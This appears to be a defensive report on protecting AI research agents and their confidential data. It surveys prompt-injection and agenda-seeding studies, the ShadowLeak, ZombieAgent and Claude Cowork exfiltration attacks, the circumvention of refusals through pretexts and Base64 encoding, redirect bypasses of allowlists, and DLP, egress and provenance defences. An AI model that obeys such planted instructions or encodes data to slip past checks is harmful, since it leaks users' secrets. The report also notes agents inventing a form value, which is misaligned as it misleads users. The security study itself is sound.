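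Results for a model don't necessarily hold for every agent built on it. *Harness Matters* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared harnesses, the software that shows a model web pages and carries out its decisions. Each agent also got a harmless version of every task, so that an agent that couldn't finish a task would get no credit for resisting the attack in it. Attacks succeeded 32.55% of the time against the open-source harnesses and less often against commercial products. That figure includes deceptive page designs and harmful requests from the user, so it isn't an injection rate. The harness and the model both had significant effects. Filtering what the model sees and keeping its plans tied to the user's goal helped against hostile pages.

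### The same order in different words

Most published defences were tested against attacks whose writers had not yet seen the defence. An adaptive attacker studies the defence and keeps changing the attack until it works. *The Framing Gap* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) measured how much effort this takes when the attacker changes only the wording.

In one study, an agent had to summarise a web page while holding a fake secret that it was allowed to send to only one trusted server. An attack counted as successful only if the agent kept the secret when it read a clean page and leaked it when it read the hostile one. Ten types of openly worded attack, including direct commands and hidden text, all failed against OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers then described the same leak as a routine part of the task, requesting the secret as an "integrity signature" on one page and as a configuration value on another.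 Each of these attacks succeeded in all 20 trials.

Small changes in wording greatly affected whether the signature attack worked. Five paraphrases of it succeeded between 0% and 100% of the time, with an average of 52%. An attacker who tried three of them would have about a 96% chance that at least one worked. Thirteen new pretexts failed in all 130 trials. An attacker's most valuable asset is therefore a page that already works, because varying it is much easier than inventing a new pretext.

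GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models would probably resist many of these pages. Even then, the ChatGPT product withstood all 48 valid trials, although the same attacks worked on a model that developers could access directly. A separate detector recognised every reworded attack, with no false alarms. This suggests that a model asked only to check a page for injections can detect one that an agent working on another task would obey. SecAlign training was less effective, and an agent trained with it still leaked in 32.5% of trials. Rahman and Kim conclude that limiting where data can go, or keeping the secret away from the model that reads pages, is more dependable than expecting the agent to recognise an attack.

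### Orders on the live web

Injections also appear on real pages. Luo and colleagues report that a large-scale 2026 search by Khodayari and colleagues found that most were invisible to human readers. Authors have also hidden prompts in academic manuscripts to influence AI reviewers.

These authors want a better review, not someone's secrets, and businesses have a similar motive to influence AI recommendations. Nestaas and colleagues, whose work Luo and colleagues summarise, changed the recommendations of AI search systems by putting instructions in web pages. They compare the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, because each site gains by adding such text but the recommendations become worthless once every site does it.

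A parser that keeps only what a person would see on the page would remove many of these injections. It would lose some legitimate hidden text, such as image descriptions for blind readers, but a research agent can usually manage without it. The parser would not remove instructions in visible text or any planted claim, which its author has no reason to hide.

### An invented metric that changes the answer

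Luo and colleagues tested whether an attacker could change a research agent's conclusion without giving it any instructions. In their "agenda seeding" attack, the attacker invents a new way to compare products and publishes pages in which one product comes out ahead, rather than claiming that it is the best.

The researchers ran 3,520 research tasks in an offline copy of a small web. They chose 20 types of consumer product, such as robot vacuums, and invented five brands of each. In each type, one brand led on three of four ordinary buying criteria, so the right recommendation was clear. The attacker wanted the agent to recommend the third-ranked brand. Each product type had 18 harmless pages, including reviews, forum threads and news articles. In a second version, the type under attack had only six harmless pages, to imitate a subject that few people write about.

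The agent made three initial searches, read the results, and wrote follow-up queries based on what it learned. After three rounds of searching, it wrote a short report with citations, a ranking and a top pick. It ran on three models: Qwen3.8-Flash, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi-K3. Without an attack, all three always picked the right product.

Each attacker could add three pages on three new domains but did not know what the agent would search for. One attacker used generative engine optimisation (GEO), which means writing pages so that AI systems favour them, and praised the product with statistics and expert quotations. Another used the same pages but added a sentence telling AI assistants to rank the product first.

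| Attack | Wrong product picked, 18 harmless pages | Wrong product picked, 6 harmless pages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Praise for the product (GEO) | 0% | 6% |
| Praise plus an order | 5% | 1% |
| Agenda seeding | 16% | 28% |

In one run on portable power stations, the attacker's buying guide agreed with the mainstream reviews but said that most of them overlooked the "Transient Load Stability Index", which doesn't exist. The guide didn't mention the attacker's product, Ampere Flow. In the next round, the agent searched for the index and found a fake laboratory report, also by the attacker, in which Ampere Flow did best. The agent then ranked Ampere Flow first, although it led on none of the four ordinary criteria.

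Direct praise failed because most of the other pages contradicted it, but none contradicted the invented index because none mentioned it. The agent searched for the index in 72% of runs with 18 harmless pages and 88% of runs with six. Nearly all the reports mentioned it.

The models differed most in what they did after accepting the metric. DeepSeek mentioned the metric in every report but picked the attacker's product in only 2.5% to 7.5% of runs. Qwen picked the product in 22.5% to 47.5% of runs, although both models resisted praise and orders about equally well. A model can evidently be good at spotting advertising but poor at judging whether a criterion matters.

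These rates don't predict how commercial products would perform. A language model wrote the harmless pages, the search engine was simple, and the tested models ran with their reasoning mode off. Luo and colleagues also reviewed 34 earlier studies and found that none had carried out a complete poisoning attack on a commercial research product, partly because doing so could mislead real users. Their experiment shows that the attack is possible, and it allows a fair comparison of defences.

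### How the defences fared

Luo and colleagues tried four defences on Qwen and DeepSeek, with 160 runs for each figure below.

| Defence | What it does | Wrong product picked under agenda seeding | Right product picked with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 20.0% | 100% |
| Injection detection | Discards pages that try to command an AI | 20.0% | 100% |
| Query anchoring | Discards follow-up searches that stray from the question | 20.0% | 100% |
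| Verification prompting | Tells the model to distrust poorly supported claims | 8.8% | 86.2% |
| Provenance tagging | Labels pages found through one site's idea | 15.0% | 100% |

The detector caught every page that contained an order and discarded no harmless pages. It flagged none of the agenda-seeding pages, because they contained no orders. It also increased the amount of text the models processed by about 69%.

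In an earlier study, FORGE, query anchoring cut the rate of successful attacks from 38.5% to 18.3% on ten queries. In the new experiment, it reduced searches for the invented metric but didn't change the conclusions. A search for a power station's stability index is close in meaning to a question about power stations, so the filter dropped only 39.2% of these searches, along with 9.1% of normal ones. The agent also often found the fake reports in its first round, before there were any follow-up searches to filter.

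Verification prompting was the only defence that prevented more than half of the wrong picks, but it worked largely by making the agent give no top pick. With no attack, 12.5% of runs ended without one. Under attack, 22.5% did, and the share that picked the right product fell from 73.1% to 66.2%. An analyst might prefer no recommendation to a wrong one, but the instruction made the agent discount good sources along with bad ones and didn't make it much better at telling them apart.

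### Edits to pages that agents already trust

Agenda seeding requires new pages, which a search engine may rank poorly. Luo and colleagues summarise an attack called WARP, in which the attacker instead edits a page that research agents already read often, such as a forum thread. The attacker doesn't need to know the user's question or which model the agent uses. With about 13 words added or changed on one page, agents retrieved the edited page in 57% to 76% of runs and cited it in 38% to 51% of reports.

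WARP measured these figures on three open-source research agents, in a simulation that altered pages as the agents fetched them. For OpenAI's and Google's products, it studied only which pages the agents retrieved and cited. A citation also doesn't prove that the page changed the conclusion. In the agenda-seeding experiment, nearly every report cited the pages that praised the attacker's product, yet at most 6% recommended it. WARP shows how easily a stranger can get material into a report, but it is weaker evidence that the stranger can decide what the report recommends.

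SafeSearch, another study in the survey, inserted one unreliable AI-written website into real search results. Across 300 test cases, the attack succeeded 90.5% of the time against the most vulnerable agent set-up, and false information that was hard to check did the most damage. But the test guaranteed the site a place in the results, which someone who merely publishes a page doesn't have. Breadcrumbing, a separate study, found that agents that follow up and cross-check often dilute the influence of a single planted page. The danger rises when an attacker can add one entry to the results of every search, because the agent's extra checking then turns up more of the attacker's pages.

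### Whether the four controls stop a planted claim

Suppose the analyst's agent opens a page claiming that competition authorities now judge mergers by a "supplier resilience test" that doesn't exist. Like an injected instruction, the claim is plain text, so it passes the browser sandbox and the malware scanner. Data-loss prevention wouldn't block a follow-up search for the test, because the search contains nothing private. An approval gate might pause the search, but the search would look like sensible research to the person reviewing it.

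So none of the four controls stops a planted claim. A related measure, refusing pages on newly registered domains, could have blocked all three agenda-seeding pages, and the bank would lose little by adopting it. It would not stop a WARP attack, which uses someone else's established site.

But the analyst still has to read the report, and may know more about mergers than the agent does. More than 95% of the agenda-seeding reports named the invented metric, so a careful reader could have noticed it and asked who uses it. An analyst who knows merger law would probably question a legal test that no colleague had mentioned.

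That protection is weakest on subjects the reader doesn't know well, which is where the agent is most useful. The reader also can't tell from the report which relevant rulings the agent failed to find. A slanted selection of real rulings would be harder to notice than an invented test. In a study that Luo and colleagues summarise, distracting evidence lowered search agents' accuracy by an average of 5.9 percentage points, even though it contained no false statements.

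Checking the sources may not help either. A report can contain dozens of citations, and few readers will open them all. A site can also use cloaking to show its hostile text only to agents, as Ayush Paul's site did with Claude's fetch tool. An analyst who opened the citation would then find a harmless page. Luo and colleagues found no study of cloaking against research agents among the 34 they reviewed, and they list how people read and trust long reports as a subject for future research. A knowledgeable reader is a safeguard, but nobody can yet measure how much protection one provides.

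### Source tagging and citation checks

Source tagging records where each piece of evidence came from. In its simplest form, the record names the publisher, so that the model and the reader can give a competition authority more weight than an anonymous blog. This helps against unknown sites, but it relies on the publisher's reputation without verifying the content. If someone edits a reputable page or adds a comment to it, the new text gets the same weight as the publisher's own.

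Luo and colleagues' provenance tagging also records what led the agent to look for a page. If a follow-up search depends on a named concept that only one site has mentioned so far, the agent's program labels any new pages from that search as having a single-source origin. The model may read them but shouldn't let them decide the conclusion. This makes sense because every page found by searching for "Transient Load Stability Index" will mention it, so ten such pages don't confirm that the index matters.

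The label appeared in only 21.2% of the agenda-seeding runs, often because the agent had already found the fake reports through its first, general searches. The attacker could also defeat the label by mentioning the metric on a second site. When the attacker did this, tagging reduced wrong picks only from 18.8% to 17.5%, a difference that could easily be chance. Counting sites can't show that sources are independent, because one person can own several sites. Luo and colleagues suggest looking instead at links between publishers, the history of each page and the date an idea first appeared, but they haven't tested this.

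A citation check, which compares each statement in the report with the page it cites, is useful even without an attacker. A 2023 study of AI search engines found that their citations fully supported only about half of their sentences, and research agents sometimes cite sources that don't exist. The check can catch both problems, but it can't catch a planted claim that the agent repeated accurately, because the attacker's page supports the sentence. The citation can even make the claim look more credible.

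Citation checks can also miss cloaking if the checker uses the same address and identifies itself the same way as the agent, since the site will show it the same hostile page. Luo and colleagues propose fetching cited pages again from an independent location and comparing the results. This requires the agent's program to save a copy of each page as it first received it. A difference might be only a routine update, but the saved copy would let the analyst see exactly what the agent read.

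## Data-loss prevention: inspecting what leaves the agent

Data-loss prevention (DLP) can catch the merger data as it leaves the bank, even after a hostile page has fooled the model. It can also catch careless search queries that no attacker prompted. A DLP policy combines a detector, which recognises sensitive content, with an action, such as blocking the message or warning the user. Unlike an allowlist of addresses, which limits where messages can go, the policy checks what they contain.

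### How DLP recognises sensitive data

The simplest detectors look for a pattern, such as a string of digits of the right length. Many harmless numbers match too, so some detectors also run a checksum, a calculation that most random numbers fail. Microsoft's *Credit card number* describes a detector for numbers of 14 to 19 digits that pass the Luhn check, the checksum that card companies build into their numbers.

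The check doubles every second digit, starting from the right, and subtracts 9 from any result above 9. It then adds up all the digits, and the total must be a multiple of 10. The table shows this for 4485 3647 3952 7352, a sample number from Microsoft's documentation.

| Digit | 4 | 4 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 7 | 3 | 9 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
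| Counts as | 8 | 4 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 9 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The second row adds up to 80, so the number passes. Changing any one digit would make it fail. But one in ten random numbers also passes, so detectors look for supporting evidence nearby. Microsoft's *What the sensitive information types in SharePoint Server 2016 look for* lists 85% confidence for a match with a card-related keyword or an expiry date within 300 characters. Microsoft's current detector deliberately ignores the reserved numbers that banks use for testing, so a team that tests its DLP with one may wrongly conclude that the detector is broken.

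The bank would need a detector that checks outgoing text for the actual values in the merger folder, because nothing in the folder has a checksum and an offer price looks like any other price.

Exact data matching compares outgoing text with a table of real records. The vendor needs only hashes of the records, and Cloudflare's *DLP Exact Data Match beta now available* explains that the customer's browser computes them before uploading. A match on a single value can still be a false alarm, so a rule can require two values together. In an example from Palo Alto Networks' *Exact Data Matching (EDM)*, the surname Smith triggers an alert only if Smith's bank account number appears within 100 characters of it. The bank could put the two companies' names, the project's code name and the offer price in its table. This would work well unless the agent wrote the price in a form that the table doesn't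 include.

Document fingerprinting recognises a document by its wording. Microsoft's version is for standard forms. The customer uploads a blank form of at least 256 characters, and Microsoft stores a hash of its word pattern. The customer can require an exact match or set how much of the text must match, from 30% to 90%. Fingerprinting could catch an agent that uploaded a whole offer letter based on the bank's template, but not one that put a single figure from the letter into a search query. It also misses password-protected files and files that contain only images.

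Trained classifiers learn from examples of a type of document, such as contracts, so they can recognise a new merger agreement that shares no listed values with the old ones. But they need enough text to classify, and a search query may have only eight words.

### Where the inspection happens

The same detectors can run in four places, which differ in what they can see.

| Where DLP runs | What it can inspect | What it misses |
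|---|---|---|
| The user's device | What the user types, pastes or uploads | Anything an agent sends from a server |
| A network proxy | Requests that pass through it, once decrypted | Requests from another company's servers |
| The agent's tool layer | Each query and address before the agent sends it | Traffic that bypasses the tools, such as that of a hijacked browser |
| The model provider | Prompts, and whatever else the provider exposes | Everything the provider doesn't expose |

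On the device, Microsoft's DLP can stop an employee from pasting card numbers into ChatGPT, or show a warning that the employee can override. Almost all web traffic is encrypted, so a network proxy has to decrypt it to inspect it. The company installs its own certificate on its machines, which lets the proxy decrypt each connection, read the contents and encrypt them again.

A monitor that doesn't decrypt traffic can record only destinations, timing and packet sizes. *ANT* (2026) tested 13 methods of analysing such data in AI agents' traffic. The methods could reveal some of what an agent was doing, but they often missed malicious tasks that resembled ordinary ones.

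If the bank runs the agent itself, the tool layer is the best place to inspect outgoing data. The agent's program can check every search query and web address as plain text, and it has a record of which confidential files the model has read. A proxy is still worth adding, because an attacker who takes over the agent's browser can send requests without using the agent's tools.

### Paraphrased, encoded and split data

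Companies originally bought DLP mainly to catch employees who email the wrong file or paste a customer list into a website. These employees usually send the data unchanged. A language model routinely rewrites text. It can turn "an offer of 18% above the share price" into "a premium of just under a fifth" without any intent to hide the figure, and exact matching would miss the second version.

An agent under an attacker's control can also encode the data, for example in Base64, a common encoding that represents any data with 64 ordinary characters. A DLP product can decode Base64 before checking the data, but an attacker can ask for a different encoding, and a model can follow almost any scheme that can be described in a sentence. Blocking every long, random-looking string isn't practical, because many legitimate web addresses contain one.

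Splitting sensitive data across several requests makes the leak even harder to detect. If the agent sends one character per request, no single request contains anything sensitive. Similarly, in Ayush Paul's attack on Claude's fetch tool, each link the agent chose revealed only a small part of the user's name.

Agents can also leak data they have combined from different records. Embrace The Red's *How Deep Research Agents Can Leak Your Data* describes a test in which ChatGPT's Deep Research could read work tickets in one service and query a second service that the tester had built. A hostile instruction encouraged ChatGPT to combine data, and it sent the name of a live system and its login details, which came from different tickets, to the tester's server in a single query. The second service offered only "search" and "fetch" functions, but the query itself contained the login details.

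### ShadowLeak: a leak from the provider's servers

In 2025 the security firm Radware found a flaw in Deep Research that exposed two weaknesses of DLP. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an attack on a user who had connected Deep Research to Gmail and the web. The attacker sent the user an email about a company restructuring that also contained instructions for AI assistants, in text that could be too small or too pale for a person to notice. When the user asked Deep Research to go through the day's emails for information about a new employee, the agent read the hostile email, found the employee's name and home address in another message, and put them into a web address that it requested from the attacker's server. The user didn't have to open the email or approve the request.

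Radware's early attempts failed. The agent detected plain requests to send out personal data, and it searched online for addresses it flagged as suspicious instead of opening them. The researchers did better once they presented the server as a company compliance system and blamed failed requests on the connection, but the agent still wouldn't put readable personal data into an address. They then asked for the data in Base64, claiming this would keep it secure. Radware reports that the attack then succeeded every time in repeated tests, but doesn't say how many it ran. Radware says the model encoded the data before passing the address to the software that opens pages, so any check at that point would have had only a harmless-looking string to inspect.

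The other weakness was that the request to the attacker came from OpenAI's servers, where Deep Research runs. It never crossed the customer's devices or network, so the customer's DLP could not inspect it. Earlier attacks such as EchoLeak made the user's own application load an image from the attacker's address, and a company can at least see that request on its network.

Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling Radware, then acknowledged it and marked it as resolved on 3 September. According to The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent*, OpenAI also confirmed the report to the press, but its statement was about improving safeguards in general. Radware doesn't describe the fix either, so customers can't tell whether OpenAI restricted the addresses that the agent may open or only made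 the model better at refusing the instructions in such emails, which would be a much weaker fix.

Radware told The Record that it had not seen anyone use the flaw in a real attack. This is only mildly reassuring, because the researchers also said a business customer would find such an attack almost impossible to detect.

Customers of a hosted agent still control what it reads. Radware, which sells protection for agents, suggests removing hidden text from emails before the agent sees them, though it considers this of limited use. It has more confidence in software that continuously compares the agent's actions with the user's goal, but only the provider can block a hosted agent's requests as they happen. ChatGPT lists the agent's steps in a side panel, as Embrace The Red points out, but a run often takes more than ten minutes and few users will watch it all.

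### What enterprise products cover

Microsoft's Purview suite extends DLP to agents in Agent 365, a service for managing a company's agents. An administrator has to add each agent to a DLP policy, as they would an employee. According to Microsoft's *Understand how agents change your data security posture*, no DLP policy governs the agent's interactions otherwise.

Microsoft says a DLP policy can block or audit what these agents and people send each other through Teams, email and shared files. Purview's audit log also covers what an agent sends to its tools, but the DLP page doesn't list tool calls, which include web searches, among the interactions a policy can block. Based on this description, the bank could find out afterwards that its agent had searched for the merger, but couldn't rely on the policy to stop the search.

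Microsoft also warns that an agent isn't notified when DLP blocks it, so its owner has to monitor the effects. Without that notice, the agent may report sending something that was blocked. But explaining each block to the model is risky, because a model following an attacker's instructions could use the explanation to find wording that gets through. If the bank builds its own check, a brief refusal would be safer than an explanation, and the program should stop the run after a few refusals.

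New content that an Agent 365 agent creates doesn't inherit the confidentiality labels of its source documents. A summary of the merger folder would therefore start out unlabelled, and a DLP rule based on labels would let it through.

Microsoft 365 Copilot has the feature closest to what a research agent needs. According to Wombatech's *Learn about using Microsoft Purview Data Loss Prevention to protect interactions*, a copy of a Microsoft help page, DLP can stop Copilot from searching the web when the user's prompt contains sensitive data. Microsoft (2025) planned to make prompt protection for Copilot generally available from late March 2026. This check would do little for the analyst, whose question contains nothing secret, because the secrets are in the folder and enter the model's context only after the run has started.

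Microsoft's controls cover less outside its own products. cloudmagazin (2026) reports that Agent 365's controls cover agents built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio but not those built on external frameworks. Microsoft lists ChatGPT Enterprise and Claude's enterprise version among the applications that Purview supports, but the capabilities differ by application. A customer should check whether support for a given application includes blocking or only a record of past conversations.

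These documents don't report how often the features they describe catch a leak. The bank can measure this by filling a test folder with invented secrets and having an agent try to send them out in plain, paraphrased, encoded and split form.

### Secrets that no single query contains

Even a perfect detector can't stop several individually harmless queries from revealing a secret together if it checks them one at a time. *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with research tasks, most of which required an agent to alternate between a company's private documents and the web. In one example, the agent searches the web twice for a fictional retailer's traffic growth in 2020. It finds the answer, 15%, in a private document and then searches the web for something else that involves 15%. Anyone who sees all three queries can guess the growth figure.

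A second model played the attacker and saw only the agent's web queries. From these, it tried to work out what the agent was researching, answer specific questions about the company, and state private facts that it had not been asked about. A run counted as a leak if the attacker got at least one private answer or fact fully or partly right.

The small model Qwen3-4B solved 48.7% of the tasks and leaked in 34.0% of runs. After the researchers trained it to solve more tasks, with no reward for privacy, it solved 59.3% and leaked in 51.8% of runs, partly because it sent about twice as many web queries. But a model can do better research without leaking more. Gemma4-31B-IT solved 63.6%, the most of the six models tested without this training, and leaked in only 9.7% of runs.

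Asking the models to protect privacy cut Gemma's leakage to 1.9% but made no difference to StepFun-3.5-Flash. Training Qwen for both success and privacy worked much better. The researchers also tried two filters that edit each query just before the agent sends it. One removes the company's name and other specifics that the agent has seen in private files, and the other removes every name, date and similar detail it recognises.

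| Qwen3-4B | Filter on queries | Tasks solved | Runs that leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | None | 48.7% | 34.0% |
| Untrained | Details from private files | 48.8% | 11.6% |
| Untrained | All details | 42.5% | 3.8% |
| Trained for success and privacy | None | 58.1% | 6.5% |
| Trained for success and privacy | Details from private files | 57.5% | 2.0% |
| Trained for success and privacy | All details | 52.6% | 1.1% |

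The narrower filter is worth using because it removed about two-thirds of the leaks and barely harmed the research. It resembles exact data matching, with a list that the agent's program builds as it reads. But the test included no attacks, and a filter that searches for names will miss encoded ones.

The results are less reassuring for the bank, whose secret is the subject of the research. When Anthropic's Opus 4.7 acted as the attacker on 100 of the tasks, it worked out what even the privacy-trained agent was researching 75.7% of the time. The original attacker succeeded 19.0% of the time. Each model graded its own guesses, so more lenient grading may explain some of the difference. Still, a capable observer can probably tell what an agent is working on from a full list of its queries.

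Gurung and colleagues describe the benchmark as a stress test. They designed the tasks to induce leaks, and the attacker saw every query from one run, with none from other users mixed in. A search provider may well see a customer's queries this way if the customer has its own account.

### What the visited sites reveal

An observer who can't read an agent's queries can still learn something from the sites it visits. In *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025) considered an observer on the path between an agent and the web, such as an internet provider. Encryption hides the pages and queries from this observer, but usually not the names of the sites, the order of the visits or the amount of data transferred.

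A research agent's question is easier to guess from the sites it visits than a person's, because the agent visits dozens of sites within minutes. The researchers ran an open-source agent on questions from public datasets and recorded which sites it opened. They then showed GPT-4o five of these questions with their lists of sites and asked it to guess the question behind each new list.

Across 20 test questions, the guesses scored 0.77 out of 1 for matching the purpose of the original and 0.52 for matching its specific subject. A language model assigned these scores, which rate similarity and not the share of information recovered. They suggest that an observer can often tell what kind of research is under way but has more trouble identifying its exact subject. Adding the timing of the visits made no consistent difference. In a separate test on invented people, a week of visits also revealed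 traits such as employment status and health insurance.

DLP can't help here, since a visit to a competition authority's site contains no sensitive data. Running the agent on five decoy questions alongside the real one lowered the purpose score to 0.565 but required many extra searches. Visiting only a tenth of the sites lowered the score to 0.61 without those extra searches, and a language model rated the reports about as highly as before. A virtual private network (VPN) would hide the sites from the internet provider, but the VPN company could then see them.

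An advantage of a hosted agent is that its traffic comes from the agent provider's servers, so the customer's internet provider never sees which sites it visits. For the same reason, the customer's DLP tools can't inspect that traffic.

### Redacting what the agent reads

The bank could remove secrets from the documents before the model sees them, for example by replacing the two companies' names with "Buyer" and "Target" and deleting the price. This is stronger than filtering queries, because a model can't encode or paraphrase something it has never read. But the remaining details may still identify the deal, such as a description of the target as the country's second-largest maker of a product.

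Redaction also fails if the agent can find the missing information elsewhere. *GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that fill in web forms, such as return requests. The user gave the agent a short summary with only the necessary information, but the form asked for something the summary left out. The agent could still open the user's full account records, and often did. While looking for the missing item, it read other private information and entered some of it in the form too.

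The test forms also encouraged users to provide extra details. On these forms, agents completed the task without disclosing anything unauthorised in 31.1% of runs when the summary was complete, and in 10.3% when it lacked one item. When the missing item was an email address for a job application, three of the six models made one up instead of looking for it.

The leaks in *GapLeak* came from records that the user had withheld but the agent could still access, so the paper doesn't show that redaction itself leaks information. A research agent doesn't normally fill in forms, but the same thing could happen at the bank. If someone deletes the price from the draft offer but leaves the lawyers' letters in the folder, an agent that needs the price may look for it in the letters.

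Cheong and colleagues also tested a check just before submission, in which a separate model compared the form with the user's summary and cleared any optional field containing information not in the summary. By their measures, this removed more than 96% of the unauthorised disclosure without reducing the number of completed tasks. It didn't change required fields, where GPT-5.4 sometimes put private details. The bank could check search queries in a similar way. A second model, shown only the analyst's question and the query, would reject any query with specifics that the question doesn't contain. This would block some legitimate follow-up searches, because a research agent is supposed to learn new names as it reads.

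### Separate runs, and leaks worth accepting

A more dependable method is to separate public and private research into two runs. In the first, the agent searches the web without access to the merger folder and saves the pages it finds. In the second, it reads the folder and the saved pages but has no web access. The first run has no private documents to leak, and the second can't send anything out, so neither has all three parts of the lethal trifecta. Embrace The Red also advises against connecting sensitive and untrusted sources in the same research run. The separation has to cover anything else the agent carries between runs, including its memory of earlier chats.

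The drawback is that the private run can't look anything up. If a lawyer's letter mentions an unfamiliar ruling, the agent can only list it as something to check. The analyst can then put the question to the public agent if they judge it safe to ask. This approach would not work for the tasks in *MosaicLeaks*, where the agent needs private facts to know what to search for. It suits the analyst's question much better because competition authorities' past rulings are public, and the agent can find most of them without knowing who is merging.

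The public run still reveals some information, because the analyst has to name an industry and perhaps a country to find similar mergers. The search provider may notice that someone at an investment bank is interested in both. Searching by hand would reveal about the same, though probably with fewer queries.

Accepting that much is reasonable for most work, and probably for this deal too if many of the bank's teams study the same industry. But the companies' names shouldn't leak, because news of an unannounced merger can move share prices. The analyst is asking about other companies' mergers, so the public agent doesn't need to search for either name. A simple DLP rule in its tool layer can block both, in case the analyst types one by mistake.

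## Restricting outgoing addresses and tracking where data came from

Data-loss prevention can only stop secrets it recognises, so an attacker can get past it by encoding a secret in a way the detector doesn't know. Two other methods work without recognising the secret. Egress control limits which outside addresses a program may contact. Information-flow control labels each piece of data by its source and blocks a request if data from a disallowed source could have influenced it.

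### How a read-only request carries data

The model can leak private text through the analyst's fetch tool by putting the text in the address it requests. A developer may still describe the tool as read-only because it sends only GET requests, which ask a server for a page. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) notes that requests that leak data this way can happen in the background, for example when an agent loads an image, so the user may never notice them.

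An agent can leak data this way without a fetch tool. Slack, Telegram and similar apps request the page behind each link in a message to build a preview. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* explains that a hijacked agent can put private data into a link in its reply, and the app's preview request then sends the data to the attacker before anyone clicks. OpenClaw on Telegram was exposed by default, though one setting turns the previews off. Slack also lets an app turn off previews for messages it posts (Willison, 2024). If the bank delivers the agent's reports through a chat app, it should turn off previews there, and its report viewer shouldn't load images from outside addresses.

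### Why a list of trusted sites is not enough

The obvious way to restrict where an agent can send data is an allowlist of sites. If the bank's agent could open only the websites of a few competition authorities, an attacker would find it hard to receive anything, since those authorities' server logs are private. But the agent is supposed to read law firms' commentary, news and company announcements too, and nobody can list all of those sites in advance. OpenAI also argues that strict lists trigger warnings so often that people learn to click through the warnings.

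Redirects are one way to get around a list of allowed sites. ChatGPT used to check links and images with a function called url_safe, which always accepted addresses on bing.com. Bing gives the sites in its index bing.com links that forward visitors to the real site. *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* (2025), an advisory from the security firm Tenable, describes how the firm used these links to make ChatGPT load images from Tenable's own site. Tenable reported the problem in December 2024, and it was still open when the advisory came out. As with internal addresses, the remedy is to check every redirect. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), the fetch tool in Managed Agents, its hosted agent service, has also applied an organisation's site list to redirects since 20 October.

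Trusted services that accept uploads are harder to deal with. In January 2026 Anthropic released a preview of Claude Cowork, an agent that works on files on the user's computer. It ran code in a virtual machine that blocked almost every outside address but allowed Anthropic's API. Two days later, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrated a theft through the API. Hidden instructions in a Word document led the agent to upload a confidential loan document to Anthropic's servers without asking the user for approval. The upload used the attacker's API key, so the file went to the attacker's Anthropic account.

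PromptArmor used Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, but the same channel also worked in a separate test with Opus 4.5, which was then among the models most resistant to injection. Rehberger had already reported the weakness in Claude's chat product. In *Claude Pirate*, published on Embrace The Red in October 2025, he suggests letting the virtual machine communicate only with the signed-in user's account. A proxy could enforce this by rejecting any request that carries someone else's key.

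*Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged the risk and said it was updating Cowork's virtual machine. Rentier Digital's personal blog post, *Claude Cowork Steals Your Files*, describes the February update as a partial fix. A similar problem came up in June, when Anthropic had to remove Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, from the sites that Claude Code could contact without asking.

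Allowlist entries should therefore be narrower than a whole site. If the bank needs a cloud storage service, for instance, the entry should specify the bank's own account and, where possible, permit only downloads.

### OpenAI's rule: addresses a crawler has already seen

After ShadowLeak, OpenAI restricted ChatGPT to opening links exactly as it received them, with nothing added. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes how the firm got past this restriction with a hostile email that supplied a ready-made address for every letter and digit. ChatGPT spelled out private data by opening these addresses one after another, without having to write or alter any itself. To keep the characters in order, Radware also supplied numbered versions of each address, one for each position in the text.

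Radware reported the attack on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December. According to the news report *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, ChatGPT now opens a link from an email only if the link meets certain conditions, such as appearing in a well-known public index.

Under the general rule OpenAI set out in January 2026, ChatGPT may open a web address automatically only if OpenAI's crawler has already recorded that exact address. The crawler records public addresses and has no access to users' conversations or accounts. If a page tricks the model into writing the offer price into an address, the crawler almost certainly won't have recorded the result, because nobody had a reason to publish it. The agent then looks for another source, or ChatGPT shows the user a warning. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* adds that,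 as far as its author knows, addresses typed by the user also count as safe for that chat.

The rule is useful because it doesn't depend on whether the model falls for an injection or how trustworthy a site seems. But it also blocks some harmless pages. An authority's case database may create a new address for each search, and a newly published ruling may not be in the index yet.

An attacker can still get addresses into the index by publishing ordinary pages and waiting for the crawler. Embrace The Red points out that many blogs already have 36 indexed pages, enough for one per letter and digit, and that a larger site could assign a meaning to each of thousands of pages. OpenAI's technical paper mentions this weakness too. Some products might also omit the check, as ChatGPT's Mac and iPhone apps once lacked the url_safe function.

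### Anthropic's rule: addresses from the user or from search

Anthropic's fetch tool, web_fetch, checks where the model got an address. Willison (2025), in *Claude API*, found the tool's approach to safety particularly interesting when it launched in September 2025. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* explains that Claude can open only addresses that the user supplied or that came from an earlier search or fetch, and may not construct its own. The page also warns that some risk remains and recommends the tool only for trusted environments or data that isn't sensitive.

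Ayush Paul's attack used links from pages Claude had already fetched. His site told Claude that AI assistants had to identify their user by finding the user's profile, one letter at a time. *The Read-Only Lie*, a blog post by אִם יִרְצֶה הַשֵּׁם, reports that each page had 27 links, one for each letter and one for a hyphen, and estimates that the attack took about 30 fetches. As in Radware's attack, the model opened only addresses that the rule allowed.

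Anthropic has since stopped its chat product from following such links. Willison (2026) reports in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* that the company paid no bounty because it said it had already found the problem internally.

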